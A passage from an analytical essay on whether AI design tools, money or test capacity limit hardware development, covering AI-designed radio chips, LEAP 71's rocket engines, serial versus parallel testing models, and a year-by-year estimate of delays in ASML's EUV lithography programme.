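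Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group that made these chips, has reservations too. He told reporters that humans cannot really understand the shapes, as Wilkins recounts. Engineers who don't know why a design works may learn little from one that fails. According to Wireless Design Online (2025), Sengupta also said that human designers still have to correct "pitfalls" and that linking several structures into a whole wireless chip was a task for future research.

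### Rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with Noyron, a program that works out designs from physics and manufacturing rules its developers write into it. The trade press often calls the results AI-generated, but Fast Company Middle East reports that Noyron isn't the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT.

LEAP 71 fired its first engine in June 2024. That December it tested four engines in four days at a site in Westcott, England, and all of them fired. One was an aerospike, in which hot gas flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* reports that it ran hotter than intended, so the engineers fired it only once and planned to cut it open. Airborne Engineering, which operates the site, also lists a long burn of a LEAP 71 engine with the same thrust,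 5 kilonewtons, in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*.

In a later campaign, the company took two engines with four times that thrust from specification to firing in under three weeks. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, the bell-shaped one ran steadily with a combustion efficiency above 93 percent. The aerospike reached full pressure but had trouble starting, and it too ran only once. These are the company's own figures.

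Over the 18 months up to that campaign, LEAP 71 averaged about one engine test a month, although it could produce a new design in days or weeks. Printing, finishing, analysing results and getting time on a test stand probably limited the pace. TCT Magazine reported that, for its first engine, the team reached the final stage with only eight hours of test time left and was unsure whether leftover metal powder still blocked the thin cooling channels.

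Hardware takes up more of the schedule as engines get bigger. The next aerospike is designed for 200 kilonewtons, ten times the thrust of the one in that campaign. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* (2026) reports that it took 289 hours to print, or about 12 days of continuous printing. In March 2026, Aspire Space, which plans to use the engine, expected to fire it for the first time later that year (Aspire Space, 2026). LEAP 71 hopes to fire a 2,000-kilonewton engine by 2029, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*.

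| Project | Designs considered | Built and tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton radio chips | 4,000 per round | Some | Performance close to prediction |
| USC radio chips | Thousands of layouts | Chips made on a standard line | Shows that factories can make the layouts |
| LEAP 71, December 2024 | Not stated | 4 engines in 4 days | All fired, one too hot |
| LEAP 71, 20-kilonewton engines | Not stated | 2 engines in under 3 weeks | One steady, one fired once |
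| Sirius Space, without an AI designer | Not stated | 4 chambers in under 3 weeks | All fired twice |

The last row is a check on the others, since human designers can also bring four variants to a test stand at once. Sirius, a French start-up, tested four combustion chambers in February 2026, each built with a different technology. Clubic's *Sirius Space Services repousse les limites du spatial européen* reports eight firings totalling 80 seconds at full power, after two years of research with the French space agency. LEAP 71 seems to reach the test stand much sooner, but a fair comparison would need engines of the same size and difficulty.

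A successful firing is also a low standard. An engine for a reusable rocket has to survive many long burns, and the hardest faults in EUV machines appeared only after long running. LEAP 71's larger engines are due to include turbomachinery, the pumps that feed an engine, according to Zawya's *LEAP 71 scales computational rocket engine development to meganewton-class thrust*. Like a scanner, an engine with pumps can have faults caused by interactions between its parts.

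### Faster tests can favour building one at a time

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) later examined the effect of better prediction when testing is slow. In its model, the developer ranks possible designs by their predicted chance of success and tests them from the top of the list. If the developer tests one design at a time, each test is worthwhile as long as the chance of success multiplied by the payoff covers the cost. If the developer tests several at once, the calculation for each design must also account for the chance that a higher-ranked design will succeed.

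For example, suppose a success is worth $100 million, a test costs $5 million, and the first five designs have success chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A developer who tests in parallel should test three designs, which gives a 66 percent chance of at least one success. A developer who tests one at a time, stopping at the first success, should be willing to test all five. This takes 2.7 tests on average and succeeds 71 percent of the time. Testing one at a time costs less on average and is more likely to succeed, but it can take up to five times as long.

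The balance therefore depends on how long a test takes. In Nelson's example, building one fighter prototype after another until one is good takes 2.5 attempts on average. Cutting a month from the prototype stage saves an average of 2.5 months in that plan, but only one month if the air force builds all the prototypes at once.

| Time to build and test a prototype | One at a time until one is good ($ million, with delay) | Three at once ($ million, with delay) |
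|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 145.0 | 137.3 |
| 10 months | 120.0 | 127.3 |

The serial and parallel plans cost the same at about 15 months. If a prototype costs $4 million instead of $10 million, the air force should build five at once, and the break-even point falls to about 11 months. Cheaper designs therefore favour parallel work, although quick testing still gives serial work an advantage. Learning from failures would add to that advantage, and a mixed plan might beat both.

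Agrawal and colleagues concluded that research organisations can settle into either slow parallel tests or fast sequential ones. An organisation may stay with slow parallel tests even if fast sequential ones would be more profitable, because it has to reorganise its testing before it benefits from better predictions. They also argue that AI may bring little gain without significant investment in testing capacity. Better prediction increases the return on a test facility, so it is a reason to build more of them.

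The clearest example of the fast arrangement is the "self-driving" laboratory, where an AI model proposes a material, a robot makes and tests a sample, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that new materials usually take 10 to 20 years of research to reach the market, and note that Canada made one of its largest federal research grants to such laboratories in 2023. But their analysis is theoretical and assumes that a positive test is always right, whereas a robot can misidentify what it has made.

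This method might suit some parts of chipmaking, such as resists and mirror coatings. A robot could mix and coat dozens of resists a day, but testing how they print would require EUV light, which for most companies means time on a shared exposure tool. That tool would limit how fast the loop could run.

A laboratory can also choose tests that improve its model instead of testing the design most likely to succeed. After its first engine, LEAP 71 tried an aerospike instead of refining that engine, because its engineers thought tests of similar designs would give them relatively narrow data. Toolmakers have the same reason to test designs that differ from one another, even when the model ranks several near-copies at the top.

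### Will AI engineers or test stands be scarcer?

People who expect AI engineers to become abundant can argue that AI could make building and testing cheaper as well as design, because much of the cost is the labour of writing control software, planning tests and studying the data. If AI did most of that work too, a component branch might cost a twentieth of what it does now, and a sponsor could afford a dozen instead of three.

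The case is stronger where only the best result counts. If each test light source in the earlier example cost $500,000 instead of $2 million, the sponsor should build ten instead of three, and the expected best would rise from 8.5 to 15.4 watts above average. A program might also suggest approaches that nobody had listed, which would have less in common with the existing designs. That would partly answer Lenfle's objection that sponsors don't start with a complete list. But if the designs all came from one program and had a correlation of 0.8, the sponsor should build only five, and the expected best would be 5.2 watts above average.

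AI engineers might also speed up the redesign work between tests. In the earlier example of a machine with five hidden faults, halving the eight-month repairs would cut the schedule from 60 months to 40, slightly shorter than the schedule with ten machines at the original repair speed. This assumes that replacement parts also arrive twice as fast, which is doubtful for mirrors that take months to polish.

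The opposing argument is that design rarely held the project up. If test sites are close to full, extra branches mostly lengthen the queue. For example, according to de Lint (2025), Europe has no affordable and readily available site for firing full-scale staged-combustion engines, the high-performance type that reusable rockets tend to need. A company that can design such an engine in weeks would still have to find somewhere to fire it. De Lint proposes a test bench for engines of up to 2 meganewtons, the thrust of the largest engine LEAP 71 has planned.

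Lithography also gives AI models little data to learn from. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) write in *AI in Science* that the gains from AI vary with the field and the stage of research. The gains are strong in data-rich work such as biology and weaker where data are sparse, where they consider human judgment indispensable. A toolmaker with a dozen prototype scanners has seen each serious fault only a few times. An AI model could learn a lot from the scanners' sensors about faults it has seen, but it would have much less evidence about a fault that first appears at higher power.

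For the near future, the scarcity argument looks stronger for complete machines, where the hardware costs far more than one more design and faults appear one after another. The abundance argument is more convincing for small parts whose physics engineers can already simulate, though much of the benefit there may come from screening designs on a computer before anyone builds them. The evidence so far fits either view because it consists mostly of successes that developers chose to publish.

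Better records could settle much of the disagreement. Toolmakers would need to report how much of a branch's cost goes to design, building and testing, and how that changes when they use AI. Developers would need to count every design they built, including the failures, and test human designs on the same stand and to the same standard. If designs from one program usually fail for the same reason, a sponsor should pay for fewer of them and use a second program.

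LEAP 71's larger engines will be a useful test. If the 200-kilonewton engine needs several redesigns and the company completes them within months, AI design is shortening serial iteration. If the redesigned engines wait a year for printers and test stands, hardware has become the limit. Waiting times at imec or Albany would provide similar evidence for chipmaking. If they rise while design costs fall, the next million dollars is better spent on test capacity than on another design.

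## How many years could money have taken off the EUV programme?

Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, admitted at a 2019 workshop that he had once "naively" predicted volume production in 2006, 13 years too early (Hofman, 2022, *Making EUV*). EUV took 22 years from the EUV LLC agreement to the first products. People who took part have described the delays in enough detail for a rough estimate of how many of those years a richer or more impatient sponsor could have saved.

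### Where the 22 years went

The alpha tools of 2006, the first pre-production machine of 2010 and the first production machine of 2013 divide the programme into four stages. In each stage, engineers spent some of the time on steps that had to be done in sequence. The rest was delay, either because funding was limited or because chipmakers could manage without EUV for a while. Nobody recorded these causes separately, so the estimates below are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could put any of them a year higher or lower.

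Thin funding probably delayed EUV the most between 1997 and 2006. VerWey concludes that research on this scale works best with $200 million to $300 million a year for five to ten years, and EUV LLC had about $83 million a year. ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999 but didn't start work on a prototype until 2001, after its European programme had produced its first results, and then it assigned only a small team. Global chip sales fell 32 percent in the 2001 crash and recovered slowly until 2005, which squeezed research budgets. Intel was still profitable and kept some of the work going by investing $20 million in Cymer and buying $90 million of Nikon's bonds. ASML might have finished the prototype two years sooner if it had put a full team on it as soon as it joined EUV LLC.

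Low urgency delayed EUV more once immersion lithography worked. The industry pushed its EUV forecast back three years when it turned to immersion in early 2004, though technical trouble caused some of the delay. In the schedule below, low urgency accounts for two and a half years, mostly before 2010.

In October 2011, ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, told investors that EUV had a "cumulative one and half year delay", in large part because investment in the light source did not match the difficulty of the task (ASML, *Q3 FY2011 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2011). On the schedule, half a year of this delay falls before 2010 and a year after it.

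ASML had the money to avoid that delay. It held €2.8 billion in cash and had recently spent €560 million buying back its own shares. Optics.org reported in *Chip makers pause for thought over 2012 demand* (2011) that Meurice had conceded in July that the company failed to recognise how complex the source was. In late 2010 ASML had decided to take more direct control of work at Cymer and Gigaphoton, and its own staff took over some project management. A larger budget would have saved that year and a half only if someone had known to spend it on the source.

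Money could have removed only small delays after 2013. Chipmakers put off a decision on EUV by six to nine months that year, because they could start developing their next generation of chips with immersion machines. But most of the six years went on raising the source power and learning to use the machine. Benschop says chipmakers needed one or two generations of chips to mature the technology before they could sell products made with it. Meurice gave part of the reason in ASML's *Q2 FY2011 Earnings Call Transcript* (2011). A new EUV process needs new masks, and the masks need new inspection, so he expected customers to spend two to three years on research that normally took one and a half.

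The table gives a central estimate in years for each cause, with a range in brackets. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the two kinds of delay.

| Stage | Actual length | Thin funding | Low urgency | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006, to the alpha tools | 9 | 2 (1–3) | 1 (0–2) | 6 (4–8) |
| 2006–2010, to the pre-production machine | 4 | 0.5 (0–1) | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 2.5 (1.5–3.5) |
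| 2010–2013, to the production machine | 3 | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 0 | 2 (1.5–2.5) |
| 2013–2019, to the first products | 6 | 0 (0–0.5) | 0.5 (0–1) | 5.5 (4.5–6) |
| Total | 22 | 3.5 (1.5–6) | 2.5 (0.5–4.5) | 16 (11.5–20) |

Without any of the delays, ASML would have shipped alpha tools in 2003 and a production machine in 2007, and the first products would have gone on sale in 2013, six years earlier than they did. The full range for that last date is 2008 to 2017, but either end would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. Even 2008 is two years later than Benschop forecast.

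The last column probably includes some time that a parallel branch could have saved. Cymer's seven years on discharge sources, for example, count here as a sequential step. But an EUV programme that ran six years ahead might have had to wait for suitable lasers.

Saving 36 months before 2006 would have been expensive. At $250 million a year, the middle of VerWey's range, six years of work would have cost $1.5 billion. Nine years at EUV LLC's rate would have cost about $750 million. The difference is roughly $21 million per month saved, close to the high end of what the published elasticities imply for a $1 billion project. These figures exclude European and Japanese spending.

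### How far a bigger budget can stretch

Money usually shortens a delay without removing it completely. Computer scientists use a formula known as Amdahl's law for a similar problem, in which adding processors speeds up only part of a calculation:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the time that must stay serial, and k is how many times faster the rest goes. If a project takes 22 years and s is 0.7, the serial part takes 15.4 years at any budget. If money doubles the pace of the rest (k = 2), the other 6.6 years shrink to 3.3 and the total falls to 18.7 years, a speed-up of 1.18 times.

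| Serial share (s) | Rest goes 2 times faster | Rest goes 4 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 years (1.54) | 10.5 years (2.11) | 6.6 years (3.33) |
| 0.5 | 16.5 years (1.33) | 13.8 years (1.60) | 11.0 years (2.00) |
| 0.7 | 18.7 years (1.18) | 17.1 years (1.29) | 15.4 years (1.43) |

The estimates in the previous table give s a value of 16/22, or 0.73, with a range from 0.52 to 0.91, so the bottom row fits EUV best. A sponsor who doubled the pace of everything except the serial steps would therefore have saved about three years.

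The top row looks out of reach because it leaves less than seven years for all the steps that had to follow one another, from the first complete test machine to a finished phone. High-NA had a head start and still took about ten years to get from the idea behind its optics to the first image. ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gives a longer estimate for the serial part. In an interview reposted as AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, he said that 80 percent of the EUV machine already existed and that the one remaining problem, getting EUV light, took 20 years. Some of those years were thinly funded, so all 20 may not have been necessary.

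With s at 0.7, the programme would have taken 18.9 years if engineers had completed each serial step in 20 percent less time and nothing else had changed. That saves almost as much time as doubling the pace of all the other work. Faster repairs, a better test stand or a crude machine that runs a year earlier can all shorten the serial steps, but adding another parallel branch usually does not.

### What the 2012 money bought

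In 2012 ASML's largest customers committed about $6 billion to the company, the closest thing to an experiment in using money to speed up EUV. Intel (2012) said in July that the aim was to bring forward both EUV and machines for larger, 450-millimetre wafers by "as much as two years".

Most of the money never reached ASML's engineers.

| Part of the programme | € million | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, 23 percent of ASML | 3,850 | Returned to ASML's other shareholders |
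| Intel, research on 450-millimetre wafers | 553 | Research over five years |
| Intel, research on EUV | 276 | Research over five years |
| TSMC and Samsung, research | 551 | Research over five years, split between EUV and other work unclear |

According to the announcement that DV Hardware reprinted, all the cash from the shares would go to existing shareholders other than the three customers. ASML seems not to have been short of cash in 2012, contrary to VerWey's description. It had reported €2.8 billion in the bank nine months earlier, and a company short of cash would hardly have given €3.85 billion to shareholders.

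The research money for EUV was therefore between €276 million and about €830 million, spread over 2013 to 2017. That is 1.4 to 4 times what EUV LLC promised in 1997, while the headline figure is 24 times that promise. In late 2011 ASML expected to spend €150 million a quarter on research, and Meurice said EUV took more than a third of the hours, which implies more than €200 million a year. On those figures, the customers' money raised EUV spending by between a quarter and four-fifths. Part of Intel's contribution was a prepayment for machines it would buy later.

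ASML's public plans from October 2011, nine months before the programme began, are a useful baseline.

| Goal | Date planned in October 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 wafers an hour at customers' sites | Summer 2012 | In October 2013, the target was 70 an hour by late 2014 |
| 125 wafers an hour | Summer 2013 | 2018 |
| Customers use EUV in production | 2013 and 2014 | First products in 2019 |
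| Factory able to build three machines a month | 2015 | About 2021 |

EUV reached customers' products at least five years later than ASML had planned before the money arrived. A year into the programme, the light source reliably produced 55 watts, while chipmakers wanted 250. Optics.org's *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reported that Peter Wennink, who had succeeded Meurice, said the company had been playing catch-up and needed another 12 to 18 months of intensive work. He also expected to ship 25 to 30 machines in 2015. Years later, Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* reported that EUV was still not in production despite "billions of dollars in funding".

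Under the programme, Intel committed to buying EUV development and production machines in advance, which gave ASML and its suppliers a reason to keep investing. In a statement that ASML published, TSMC's co-chief operating officer said the money would help "secure and accelerate" EUV. Securing it may have mattered more, because the five-year commitment protected the work from the kind of budget cuts that had hurt it after 2001. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer that October, though the money customers paid for ASML shares cannot have paid for it.

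Management may have mattered more than either. Stefan Wurm, who directed lithography at SEMATECH, said in Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013) that the pace picked up in 2011, when ASML "stepped in and took more ownership of the source" and invested more in it. The customers signed a year later. But the change Wurm noticed does not stand out in the longer record of source power.

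Nobody can know how EUV would have fared without the 2012 money. Chipmakers might have given up on it, or ASML might have slowed down when the light source fell short again. But by 2013 ASML had the cash, the customers and the source company, and EUV still took another six years. This is consistent with the estimate that thin funding caused almost no delay after 2013. Extra money in 2001, when a small team was building the alpha tool, would probably have saved more time than the same amount in 2012.

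### If AI makes every month more valuable

Demand for AI chips raises the cost of waiting for a better machine. In Nelson's fighter example, a tenfold rise in the cost of delay doubles the best number of prototypes, but the expected time stays above the 40-month minimum no matter how high that cost rises.

| Cost of a month's delay ($ million) | Best number of prototypes | Expected time (months) | Expected development cost ($ million) |
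|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 46.5 | 90.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 41.4 | 112.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 40.2 | 150.3 |

Raising the value of time tenfold saves five months. Raising it tenfold again saves little more than one month but increases development spending by a third.

The same thing would happen to a new lithography machine, and there may be less delay to remove than in 1997, because ASML can now pay for its own research and owns its source maker. The effect of AI demand on urgency is harder to judge. In 2011 Meurice estimated that 15 layers printed with EUV would take 30 to 40 layers with immersion machines, and chipmakers accepted such extra exposures for years rather than pursue EUV at any price. Today they can print finer patterns by exposing a layer more than once on the EUV machines they already own. If AI demand fills those machines, each extra exposure reduces the output a chipmaker can sell,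 which gives it a stronger reason to pay for a successor than it had in 2004.

Higher demand also puts pressure on the factories that build existing machines, and opinions differ on how fast they can expand. Those who expect rapid growth argue that a customer who earns enough from AI will pay for new factories, guarantee orders to suppliers and tolerate high prices. ASML's own plans have at times been ambitious. According to van Gerven's *Hyper-NA after high-NA?*, it intended to increase output from about 35 EUV machines a year to 90 by 2025, or by 27 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in about three years and grow tenfold in just under ten. Someone who expects AI to cause much faster industrial growth might imagine output doubling every year, and so growing tenfold in a little over three years.

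ASML built well below 90 machines in 2025, partly because orders had weakened before the current surge. It also missed its 2011 plan to build three machines a month by 2015, because the machine was not ready. Neither miss is encouraging for a forecast that depends on toolmaking growing faster than it ever has.

Those who expect physical bottlenecks have more direct evidence. According to Hofman, Sheila Leenders, who ran ASML's EUV factory, said in 2022 that raising capacity across the supplier network was harder than hiring people and building cleanrooms. That year the company wanted to go from 40 machines to about 60. Van Gerven describes daily delivery problems at the time, while hundreds of people started new jobs at the company's headquarters in a typical week. Patel forecasts an EUV bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, assuming that toolmakers will not catch up before then.

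The bottleneck view looks right for the next few years, because mirrors and lasers take a long time to make, installers take a long time to train, and AI firms are already willing to pay. It is weaker over ten years, because suppliers who held back in 2011, doubting that EUV would ever work, no longer doubt it, and a decade is long enough to build new mirror factories and train people to run them.

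Rapid growth could also slow development of the next machine. In *ASML CEO Fouquet* (van Gerven, 2025), Fouquet said "the faster you grow, the less efficient you get" and that he was reorganising the company because growth had left its engineers with too much red tape. Engineers who fix faults in one generation of machine often design the next, so a toolmaker that doubles its output may have to choose whether they fix current machines or design new ones.
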